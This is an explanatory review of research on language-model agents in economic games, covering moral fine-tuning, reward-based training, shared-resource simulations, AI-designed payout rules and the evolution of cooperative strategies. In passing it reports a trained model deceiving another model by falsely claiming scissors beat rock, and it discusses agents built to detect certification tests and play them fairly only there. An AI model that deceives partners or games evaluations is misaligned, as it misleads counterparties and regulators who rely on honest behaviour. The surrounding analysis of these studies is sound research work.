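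The best evidence that the model learned a formula comes from one set of payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 45 each, but a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 10, so a pair does better in total if exactly one of them defects. With the beliefs used in training, the universalising formula recommends the odd strategy of opening with defection, defecting on a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. A version of the agent without cues about its identity chose this strategy in essentially every session, but switched to ordinary conditional cooperation for the other five sets of payoffs. Under the formula, conditional cooperation scores highest for four of those five sets and less than half a point below the best strategy for the fifth. A model that had merely learned to be nice would not behave this way. The main version of the agent followed the formula much less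 closely, and with the payoffs above it opened with cooperation 90 percent of the time.

The self-interested agent seems to have learned "1|0|0" as the usual answer. It opened with cooperation in every session, although under the beliefs used in training, cooperating first is the better move for only one of the six sets of payoffs. Under the beliefs it stated itself, it should always have defected. When two cooperators get 45, for example, its stated beliefs make cooperating worth about 27 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect the training set, because the examples that best distinguished self-interest from other preferences often had a selfish player open with cooperation.

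The ultimatum game gives a similar result. When the unequal split left the responder with 15 points, the self-interested agent always rejected it and took 10 instead, and the universalising agent rejected it 98 percent of the time. Neither formula justifies rejecting the offer, because accepting brings more points. Both agents also always proposed an equal split, so a copy of either would never make the unequal offer.

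In the trust game, the self-interested agent returned a share 55 percent of the time, although it should never have done so. It was also more generous when keeping the money would have paid more. These results deserve less weight because the printed prompt is inconsistent about which opening move gives the second player a choice.

The test conditions may have caused some of these errors. The models had learned to write out their reasoning before answering, but the tests limited them to about 20 characters, so they had to answer immediately. A preference that guides an agent only when it can write out its calculations would still be useful, and Lu and colleagues could have checked for one by allowing longer responses.

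### Cars, prices and safety tests

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents in situations unlike the training games, starting with questions about self-driving cars that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had asked people in 2016. About three quarters of people said that a car should swerve and kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians. GPT-4o and both fine-tuned agents said so every time, so this question does not distinguish between the three models.

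Another question asked how likely the agent was, from 0 to 100, to buy a car programmed to save the most lives if it was riding with a family member or with a coworker. The universalising agent averaged 66 with a family member and 67 with a coworker, the untrained GPT-4o averaged 66 and 71, and the self-interested agent averaged 20 and 87.5. Lu and colleagues interpret the self-interested agent's scores as self-interest responding to changing stakes. But the agent is a passenger in both versions, so a selfish buyer should want the car that protects its passengers, and the self-interested agent rated that car at 0 and 1. The spread of its answers implies that it wanted neither car about four times out of five when riding with a family member.

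In the pricing test, two agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. If each agent sets its best price given the other's, both charge 1.47 and earn a combined 44.6. If they priced like a single monopolist, they would charge 1.93 and earn a combined 67.5. The researchers used two prompts, which they call collusive and competitive. In the collusive prompt, they warned the agents against undermining their profits. In the competitive prompt, they encouraged risky exploration and mentioned that an agent sells more when it undercuts its rival.

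With the collusive prompt, pairs of untrained models ended at an average price of 1.84, self-interested pairs at 1.73 and universalising pairs at 1.64. With the competitive prompt, the averages were 1.53, 1.47 and 1.44, in the same order. Each average comes from only three runs. Lu and colleagues consider the universalising agents' low prices consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt.

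The formula implies a different result, because two firms that charge the same price earn the most at the monopoly price. With a κ of 0.5, two such firms would settle on about 1.71 in a single round. Under the collusive prompt, the self-interested pairs came closer to this price than the universalising pairs did. Under the competitive prompt, the universalising pairs charged less than the theory predicts even for selfish firms. The formula does not count customers' gains from low prices, because customers are not in its reference group. Fine-tuning clearly changed how the agents set prices, but not in the direction of the intended preference.

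Scores changed most on the safety benchmarks. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.84. The fine-tuned model also did well on a test of social bias and refused slightly fewer harmless requests, while its factual accuracy stayed about the same. Lu and colleagues report scores for only one fine-tuned model, which Chen, Hansen and Lu identify as the universalising one in a later policy paper, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*. Without scores for the self-interested model, we can't tell whether the moral content helped or whether 400 examples of careful arithmetic would have had the same effect.

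### Rewards instead of worked examples

A developer can also fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this with the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" and showed what both players had done in the previous round.

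One reward was the model's own points. A rule-based reward was −3 whenever the model defected against a partner who had just cooperated, and zero otherwise. A welfare-based reward was the sum of both players' points. Another reward combined the model's own points with the rule's penalty.

In training against a partner that copied its previous move, the model learned to defect when rewarded for its own points, to follow the rule under the rule-based reward, and to cooperate under the welfare-based reward. Under the combined reward, it cooperated about half the time but avoided defecting against cooperators. The model rewarded for its own points scored poorly even on that measure, since steady defection against this partner earns 1 point a round and steady cooperation earns 3. Training probably rewarded each move only for that round's points, so the model never learned that its partner would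 retaliate.

Tennant and colleagues also trained the model on a selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation rose after the switch, though not to the level of models given the moral reward from the start. In later tests, the switched models played much like those trained only on the moral reward, but their choices fell further short of the best possible moral reward. The researchers call this change "unlearning", meaning that the model changes its priorities, not that it forgets how to be selfish.

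The models then played four other games with new names for the actions. The model trained on the rule almost never defected against a cooperator in any of them, and mostly defected after a defection. The welfare-trained model cooperated in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating adds 2 points to the total whatever the partner does, so a model that maximises the total behaves identically to one that always picks the first action. One of the new games distinguishes the two. It pays each player 4 if both choose the action labelled "defect", 1 if both choose "cooperate", and 0 if they differ. Against a partner who chooses at random, "cooperate" earns the pair 1 point on average and "defect" earns 4. The welfare-trained model still picked "cooperate", so it had not learned to maximise welfare.

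The rule-trained model's success is also less impressive in this game, where "defecting" on a partner no longer means taking advantage of them. Following the rule there only shows that the model reacts to its partner's choice of action.

Swapping the labels, so that "action1" meant defecting and "action2" meant cooperating, made the selfish model look very moral and the morally trained models look worse. The models had learned which word to output, and they kept outputting it even though the payoffs in the prompt showed that its meaning had changed. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. In a version without numbers, where the choice was between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it alone, the models' choices were closer to random but still leaned toward what they had been trained to do.

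Labels may also explain why the self-interested GPT-4o agent turned down money in the ultimatum game. In its training examples, the right answer after a first move called RIGHT was always EAST. The ultimatum prompt uses the same words, and there EAST after RIGHT appears to mean rejecting the offer. The agent accepted when it would lose 30 points by rejecting, but when it would lose only 5, it may have rejected because it followed the pattern from training. Lu and colleagues did not swap the labels, so this remains a guess.

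### Training with a partner that also learns

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models in longer games against copies of themselves. When each copy learned from its own reward, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily, including those that had started out fairly cooperative. Rewarding agents individually can therefore produce selfish play even when nobody intends it.

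In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on who has the better hand in rock-paper-scissors. Each player sees only their own hand, sends one message, and then asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get shares in proportion to their requests. Two honest players who always leave the coins to whoever values them more each average 50 points a round.

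The table shows average points per round for three ways of training a small Qwen 2.5 model.

| Trained on | With a partner trained the same way | With a greedy partner | What the greedy partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the sum is the same as giving the agent an altruistic weight of one half, and the result is nearly perfect cooperation that a greedy partner can easily exploit. Advantage Alignment, a method that Piche and colleagues adapted from earlier work on small networks, makes the agent's concern for its partner depend on how the game has gone. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than the average alternative. The agent learns from

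own advantage now + c · (own advantages so far) · partner's advantage now

where c is a positive constant and recent rounds count for more. If the agent has done well so far, the second term rewards it for helping its partner. If it has done badly, the term becomes negative and rewards it for hurting its partner. This amounts to an altruistic weight that changes sign, and it produces an agent that retaliates and then forgives.

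A new model trained to exploit such an agent learned to cooperate with it instead. A model given the same kind of training against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to swindle it. The trained model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this.

However, the agents trained with Advantage Alignment do not seem to care much about their partners. Paired with the unconditional cooperators, they took 44.9 points and left their partners 37.1, though an altruist would have had no reason to exploit them. Their cooperation is mostly a good strategy against partners who can respond. The training is also unreliable. Two of eight runs produced greedy agents, and when Piche and colleagues tried the method on another model, Olmo 3, it ended up producing malformed text in all three runs.

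### What a convincing test would need

Trained preferences sometimes carry over to new situations, but the evidence so far is much stronger for new payoffs in a familiar game than for new games. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains to establish this transfer, but they point to other evidence that narrow training can have wide effects. For example, fine-tuning models to write insecure code made them behave worse in many unrelated settings, and a 2026 study found that rewarding beneficial traits in one domain improved results on many tests outside it. Wide effects alone do not show that a particular utility function has transferred. The universalising agents' prices also changed, but the formula does not predict those prices.

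In *MoralReason*, An and Du use reinforcement learning on a model's moral reasoning to try to make the model apply one moral framework consistently to scenarios it did not see in training. Their dataset pairs 680 ambiguous moral scenarios with reasoning written for each of several frameworks.

Chen and colleagues want regulators to use economic games to certify AI agents. Certification would give companies a reason to cheat, and a company could add a layer that recognises the standard games and makes the agent play them fairly. As a defence, Chen and colleagues propose varying the payoffs and framing unpredictably, which would expose an agent that plays "fair" whatever the payoffs. Regulators would treat software that detects the test the way emissions law treats devices used to cheat on exhaust tests. The label swaps by Tennant and colleagues suggest that such tests should also vary the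 names of the actions, because training can produce the same kind of failure even when the company doesn't intend to cheat.

The models in these experiments are also old. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 are from the same year. GPT-4o started out too cooperative, so training it to be selfish meant making it cooperate less. The reasoning model o3-mini almost never cooperated and accepted every offer in the ultimatum game. Without any fine-tuning, it fit the self-interested formula much better than the agent trained on that formula. Lu and colleagues did not try to make such a model universalise, which would mean teaching it to give up points that it currently takes.

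## Keeping a shared resource alive: groups of language models and an AI that sets the rules

Fine-tuning is meant to build concern for others into each player. A designer can instead leave the players unchanged and build that concern into whoever sets the rules. Researchers have tried both approaches with resources that regrow if users leave enough behind. In some experiments, language models share a lake and have to restrain themselves. In others, an AI decides how much each person receives from a common pool.

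### Five agents and a lake

Most of the work with language models uses GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals all the catches, and the agents talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A group succeeds if the lake lasts 12 months.

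A group can take at most half the stock without shrinking it, which is 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 in the second month and 40 in the third, when the agents try to take 60 and empty the lake. They catch 160 tons in total, whereas they would catch 600 in a year by taking 10 each per month.

Each agent still has a reason to overfish. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 11. The next month starts with 98 tons instead of 100. If the group then catches 2 tons less to restore the stock and shares this loss equally, the fifth agent gains 1 ton and loses 0.4. But the agents meet every month and see one another's catches, so even selfish agents may hold back. A lake that survives is therefore not evidence of a social preference. The same is true of the apple patches in Harvest and of the commons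 game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat et al., 2017), an earlier study of learning agents.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in equivalent games about a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full year in 53 percent of runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did, and several used up the resource in the first month. These models are long out of date, but why they failed is still of interest. When asked to choose a catch on their own, they picked a sustainable one at most 30 percent of the time, and differences in this ability explained 92 percent of the variation in how long the models' groups lasted. Many of them may have failed because they couldn't work out what would happen to the lake, not because they cared too little about the other agents.

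Discussion helped the four models that had done best. When Piatti and colleagues removed it, overuse rose by 22 percent. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. But they could talk only after the first catch, which was too late for a group that emptied the lake immediately.

The agreements were also fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents played for three months before a newcomer joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

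### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Piatti and colleagues then tried to make the agents universalise. They added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the sustainable limit and warned that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than that. On average, groups lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units.

In their *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiments with three runs per setting. The table shows how many months the lake's fish stock lasted on average.

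| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

Without the sentence, every GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake before the agents could talk to each other. Since 20 tons is a fifth of the stock, they may have been trying to share it fairly. They got a perfect score for equality, but they had divided the whole stock instead of the amount that would grow back. With the sentence, they took 10 tons each month and caught the maximum of 120 tons each over the year.

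The sentence probably did not give the agents a universalising preference. GPT-4o's groups lasted all 12 months without it, but they were too cautious and caught only 71 tons per agent, compared with 116 when the sentence was included. A reminder to consider others should not make agents take more fish, but information about how much they can safely take would. Silverio and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Reproducibility Study*. The improvement there came mainly from the number in the prompt rather than the principle, and prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

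Newer models seem to need an explicit limit less. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that older models benefited greatly from one, while newer models coped better when the limit was only implied. In a run from *Theory of Scene* (2026), all five agents took 10 tons in the first month, although nobody had proposed that amount. The paper prints one agent's reasoning, which started from how fast the fish regrow.

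A better test for a universalising preference would give the agents the number but hide who caught what, so that nobody could single out an overfisher. An egoist would then take an extra ton, because it gains 1 and loses about 0.4. A universaliser would consider that if all five took an extra ton, each would gain 1 and lose 2.

### Mixed groups and a change of story

If one agent overfishes in the first month, the group can still save the lake by fishing less for a while. For example, if one agent takes 20 tons and the others take 10 each, the next month starts with 80 tons. If every agent then takes 10 tons a month, the stock falls to 60, then to 20, and the lake is empty in the fourth month.

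Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups faced this problem. When four DeepSeek-V3 agents played with one GPT-4o-mini agent, the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first but cut its catch after the others spoke to it. The DeepSeek agents caught less than usual when necessary, and the lake lasted 12 months in every run. With four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, it lasted only 3.7 months on average, about as long as it would have if everyone had kept to 10 tons after the first month. With three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three lasted the year, and no run did with fewer DeepSeek agents.

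Curvo and colleagues also replaced the fishery with a shared house, where the agents have to clear away rubbish before it makes the house unliveable. They kept the mathematics the same, but GPT-4o-mini and several other models that had emptied the lake within two months now lasted all 12 months. The researchers suggest that the models treat losses differently from gains. They also noticed that agents in the house discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, while agents at the lake never did. An agent with a stable concern for the others would probably behave more similarly in both games.

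In one-shot games, reasoning models often cooperated less than other models. In GovSim, however, van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model could keep GovSim's shared resource alive, which only much larger models had done in 2024. These findings are compatible because careful calculation favours defection in a one-shot dilemma but restraint when fishing a lake that one will need again next month.

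### Norms when nobody spells out the payoffs

GovSim's instructions explain exactly how the fish regrow. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that models may solve such games by recalling strategies from their training data. In the paper's own game, agents must infer the consequences of their actions from their own results and what they see of other agents' results. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and the same effort catches fewer fish as the stock shrinks. Agents also consume a fixed amount each round and starve if their savings run out. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and after each round they propose and vote on a group norm.

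Before using language models, the team tested the game with simple programmed agents that sometimes copied the strategies of higher earners. When the team switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation soon collapsed. Altruistic groups, which started with low limits on their own catch, did better than selfish groups when the fish regrew slowly, but worse when the fish regrew quickly, because they caught too little to live on.

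The language models began with a short norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". In preliminary runs, most groups collapsed by about round 50, so the researchers stopped the main runs there. Models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation and formed norms. A model's success in GovSim may therefore depend partly on having the regrowth rules in its prompt.

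### Agents that elect leaders and write laws

Players can also set rules for themselves. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Candidates were prompted with social value orientations ranging from competitive to altruistic. Each cycle, they proposed fishing policies and the group elected one of them. Elected leadership raised survival time by 129 percent and a measure of social welfare by 55 percent. The agents most often elected candidates prompted to care about the group's reward. The winning policy was advisory, and each agent still chose its own catch. The leader also saw everyone's true catches and reported on them, so some of the benefit may come from shared information, as it did with the universalising sentence.

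In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write binding laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved. The eight models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game, and the full lake could supply 10 per agent. Even so, groups without laws completed 12 rounds with no one starving in only 52.5 percent of runs, compared with 75 percent for groups with laws. This difference is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons.

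In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents. Groups without laws never avoided starvation, and groups with laws avoided it in 2.5 percent of runs. The agents often proposed expelling a member, but laws that named the member to expel passed only 1.6 percent of the time across all versions of the game. In a controlled test, Rehm had models vote on the same expulsion law under different conditions. They approved it 8 percent of the time when a preview named the victim and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. In another test, changing one sentence of the prompt raised the share of agents that voted for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Such large shifts are hard to explain if the models place a fixed weight on others' welfare.

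Extended reasoning and a treasury of 100 units that the agents could redistribute by law each raised success in the harsh version to 27.5 percent, or 11 runs in 40. All 11 groups that succeeded with extended reasoning had reduced their membership, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with the treasury kept everyone. A designer who wants a group to treat its members well may achieve more by giving the group spare resources than by having its members reason for longer.

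### An AI that divides the proceeds

The other approach leaves the players' preferences alone. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to divide the proceeds of a public goods game among people. In each of ten rounds, four players decided how much of an endowment to put into a fund, which grew by 60 percent. One player's endowment was always 10 coins per round, and the other three all received the same amount as each other, which was 10 coins or fewer.

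Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, and everyone contributes half. The fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8. If the players share it equally, each gets 3.2. If the fund pays people in proportion to what they put in, the rich player gets 8 and the others get 1.6 each. A third rule pays people in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. It also gives everyone 3.2 here, but it would give nothing to somebody who contributed nothing. Under this rule the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.2, so a selfish rich player would keep the money.

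To find a rule that people would like better, Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing under many different rules. They then trained neural networks to simulate players by predicting a person's next contribution from the game so far. Using reinforcement learning, they searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, who were more likely to vote for rules that paid them more relative to their endowment. Finally, they tested the resulting rule on new people, who played ten rounds under it and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again for money.

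The AI's rule paid people mainly by the fraction of their endowment they contributed, but gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. It won 66 percent of the votes against equal shares, 61 percent against payment by amount contributed, and 54.5 percent against payment by fraction of endowment contributed, though it had no advantage over this last rule when endowments were most unequal. It also won 62 percent of the votes against human referees who had practised for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

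The researchers also trained a version on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. With unequal endowments, this version paid out mostly to the three poorer players, presumably because they had most of the votes. When real people played under it, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone did worse. Overall, 57 percent of participants preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. With equal endowments, the two rules were about equally popular.

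### An AI that manages a pool

In that game, players received new endowments every round, so nothing could run out. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave the AI a pool that could. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the AI divides some or all of the pool among four people, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent.

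If the AI gives each player 50 units, the players can refill the pool by each returning five sevenths, about 35.7 units, and keeping 14.3. But if the AI always shares the pool equally, each unit a player returns adds 1.4 units to the pool and the player gets back a quarter of that, or 0.35 units, so a selfish player returns nothing.

The team compared the AI with fixed rules of the form

offer = w · (equal share of the pool) + (1 − w) · (share in proportion to what the player last returned)

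where w is 1 for equal sharing, 0 for proportional sharing and 0.5 for a mixture. As before, the researchers trained the AI on simulated players that imitated people. This time its objective was the total amount that players kept, added up over all players and rounds, with no bonus for equality or votes. They then tested each rule on 40 new groups for 40 rounds.

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted | Games in which all four players were still active |
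|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI | 65% | about 36% |

Equal sharing encouraged free riding. Under proportional sharing, a player who returned nothing even once got nothing from then on, and often only one player was left. Groups under the AI kept about 150 percent more in total than groups under proportional sharing and divided it more equally. But the AI kept all four players active only slightly more often than the mixed rule did, and about a third of its games still ended early.

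The AI cut off players who returned nothing, usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to draw them back. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally as the pool grew. The researchers confirmed this by misreporting the pool's size to it in simulated games, which changed its offers in the same way.

They then wrote a simpler rule that behaves similarly by setting w to (pool/200)^22. The table shows what each player receives next if three players returned the same amount last round and the fourth returned nothing.

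| Pool | w | Free rider's offer | Offer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Sharing is equal only when the pool is nearly full. If equal sharing began earlier, a returning player would receive too little to take part properly.

With new groups of people, the simple rule brought in about as much as the AI and produced less inequality. A retrained AI later did slightly better in total, but players clearly preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The comparison gave the simple rule an advantage, though, because the researchers explained how it worked but told players only the AI's goal. All the participants came from the UK and the USA.

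### What each approach assumes about the players

In GovSim, no authority sets rules for the agents, so the lake's survival depends on each agent's inclinations and ability to calculate. A single agent with other goals can do serious damage, as the greedy newcomer did. Koster and colleagues' AI controls the whole supply and can work even if the players don't care about one another, but it has to predict accurately how they will respond. Its simulated players reproduce whatever mixture of fairness, spite and habit people brought to the original games. If later players have different motives, perhaps because they are AI agents, the rule may stop working.

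Other designers assume selfish players from the start. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI-designed rules, describes a simulated economy in which an AI sets taxes to maximise total income multiplied by equality. Each player maximises its after-tax income minus a penalty for the work it does. The redistribution rule trained on simulated egoists failed, which is a reason to be cautious about using such a tax policy on people.

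With either approach, someone still has to choose whose welfare counts. An AI that maximises votes can neglect a minority, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper. If the AI instead maximises the total that players keep, how they share it matters only where the division affects what they return.

Both approaches also rely on the same players living with the consequences. An agent that overfishes faces the others again next month and finds fewer fish, and a free rider whom the AI has cut off remains in the game and can be tempted back. Gupta and colleagues' altruistic agents may start with a norm about future generations, but they are the only ones who will use the lake. Other experiments have people vote on how much to leave for a later group. In the 2025 game, the AI's objective counts only what the current four players keep, and anything left in the pool at the end is lost.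 If the AI knew which round was the last, it would score highest on that objective by handing out the whole pool and getting nothing back. A designer could also count later players' earnings in the objective.

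## Whether cooperative agents last when the highest earners are copied

In most of these experiments, the same agents play from beginning to end. In practice, users can switch to another model or prompt when they see someone else's agent earning more, and developers can drop versions that do badly. A cooperative agent therefore has to both benefit its group and earn enough that somebody keeps using it.

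### How copying can eliminate cooperators

Suppose four agents each have 1 point and can either keep it or put it into a fund. The fund doubles the points it receives and shares them equally among all four.

| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

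Each additional cooperator raises the group's total by 1 point, but in every mixed group defectors earn 1 point more than cooperators. If agents copy the highest earner in their own group, defection spreads until everyone earns 1 point instead of the 2 they would earn if all cooperated. An altruist that keeps cooperating with egoists therefore earns less than they do and, because no agent copies it, disappears. Copying within a single group likewise favoured the model that contributed least in the disaster game of Huynh and colleagues.

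Copying across groups can instead favor cooperation. Four cooperators playing together earn 2 each, while four defectors earn 1 each, so a defector who looks at the other group has a reason to start cooperating.

*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) lists five mechanisms that the biologist Martin Nowak says can make natural selection favour cooperation: kinship, repeated meetings, reputation, networks in which agents mostly meet their neighbours, and competition between groups. Researchers have tried several of these with language models.

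### Strategies that retaliate

An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can protect itself by cooperating only while the partner does. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models write strategies that survive this way. With each of three prompts, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One prompt described the game directly, another also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and a third presented the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. GPT-4o then turned every strategy into a short program, so no language model made decisions during play.

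The researchers gave each agent in a population of 12 an attitude. For every match, an agent draws one of its attitude's 25 strategies at random, and all the agents play each other for 1,000 rounds. The simulation then clones one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and the clone replaces an agent chosen at random. This repeats until only one attitude is left. If attitude made no difference to earnings, the probability of aggressive agents taking over would equal their share of the starting population.

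In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over, as a range across models and prompts. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10 percent chance of turning into its opposite.

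| Starting population | Expected by chance | 2025 study, no noise | 2025 study, noise | 2026 study, no noise | 2026 study, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 4–19% | 15–37% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 35–66% | 41–63% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

The payoffs explain why aggression usually failed without noise. When GPT-4o wrote strategies under the direct prompt, an aggressive agent averaged 2.09 points a round against a cooperative one, which got 1.55, but two cooperative agents got 3 each. By my calculation, cooperative agents in a balanced population average 2.47 points and aggressive ones 2.08. With eight aggressive agents out of 12, the cooperative agents meet each other too rarely to gain an advantage, and both kinds average 1.94. Aggressive agents took over in 66 percent of the runs that started this way,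 almost exactly their share of the starting population.

Noise removes most of this advantage. The cooperative strategies mostly begin by cooperating and then copy the partner's last move, so one accidental defection can set off a series of retaliations. Two cooperative agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies under the direct prompt earned 2.99 points each without noise and 2.07 with it. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also hides mild aggression, because the victim can't tell it from a mistake. For the four newer models, noise raised the average rate of aggressive takeovers from 13 to 29 percent when the population started balanced, and from 42 to 65 percent when it started with an aggressive majority. Both figures with noise are close to chance. Aggressive agents that started as the majority did better than chance in three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt (the paper's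 text counts two), all involving Google's models.

A takeover by "aggressive" agents can be less harmful than it sounds. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, aggressive takeovers from a balanced start rose from 2 to 23 percent. But the rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 points a round against one another, compared with 1 point for the originals. Both papers warn that self-criticism makes aggression more viable, though it seems to do so largely by making aggressive strategies cooperate more.

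Zúñiga Bolívar found larger differences between companies than between generations of models, but each newer model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so programming skill may account for some of the differences.

Reciprocity can also benefit selfish agents, so these results show that a way of playing survives selection, but not that concern for others does. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, prompts replicated and mutated among 50 GPT-4o agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation lasted over 100 generations, though its stability depended heavily on which agents could interact.

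Cooperation also depends on how strictly agents copy high earners. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) uses a mathematical model of repeated games and finds that cooperation does best when selection is strong but imperfect. If agents almost always copy whoever earns more, the population gets stuck in defection.

### Reputation among strangers

An agent can't retaliate against a partner it never meets again, but other agents can still reward or punish that partner for its reputation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with the donor game. Twelve copies of a model start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. In each round, a donor gives up any number of its units and the recipient gets twice as many. The donor sees how much the recipient last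 gave and to whom, how much that partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds back.

After the game, the six richest agents survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and write their own versions. The researchers call each round of copying a generation. A generation passes on its strategies but none of its resources, and the next one starts with 10 units per agent again. Because an early generation cannot reduce what a later one starts with, the experiment does not test concern for future people.

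Over ten generations, donations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation donated between 50 and 54 percent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs some minimum of initial generosity to avoid mutual defection, which is plausible but hard to establish from five runs. GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in all five runs. In several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs, cooperation rose at first and then collapsed.

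When donors saw only the recipient's last donation instead of the longer record, cooperation rose less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. This fits the theory of reputation. If an agent refuses to give to somebody stingy, an observer who sees only the refusal will think the agent is stingy too, while one who also sees the recipient's record can recognise the refusal as punishment.

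In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06 percent of encounters and ended up richer on average than when the option wasn't available. Gemini agents did it in 14 percent and ended up much poorer.

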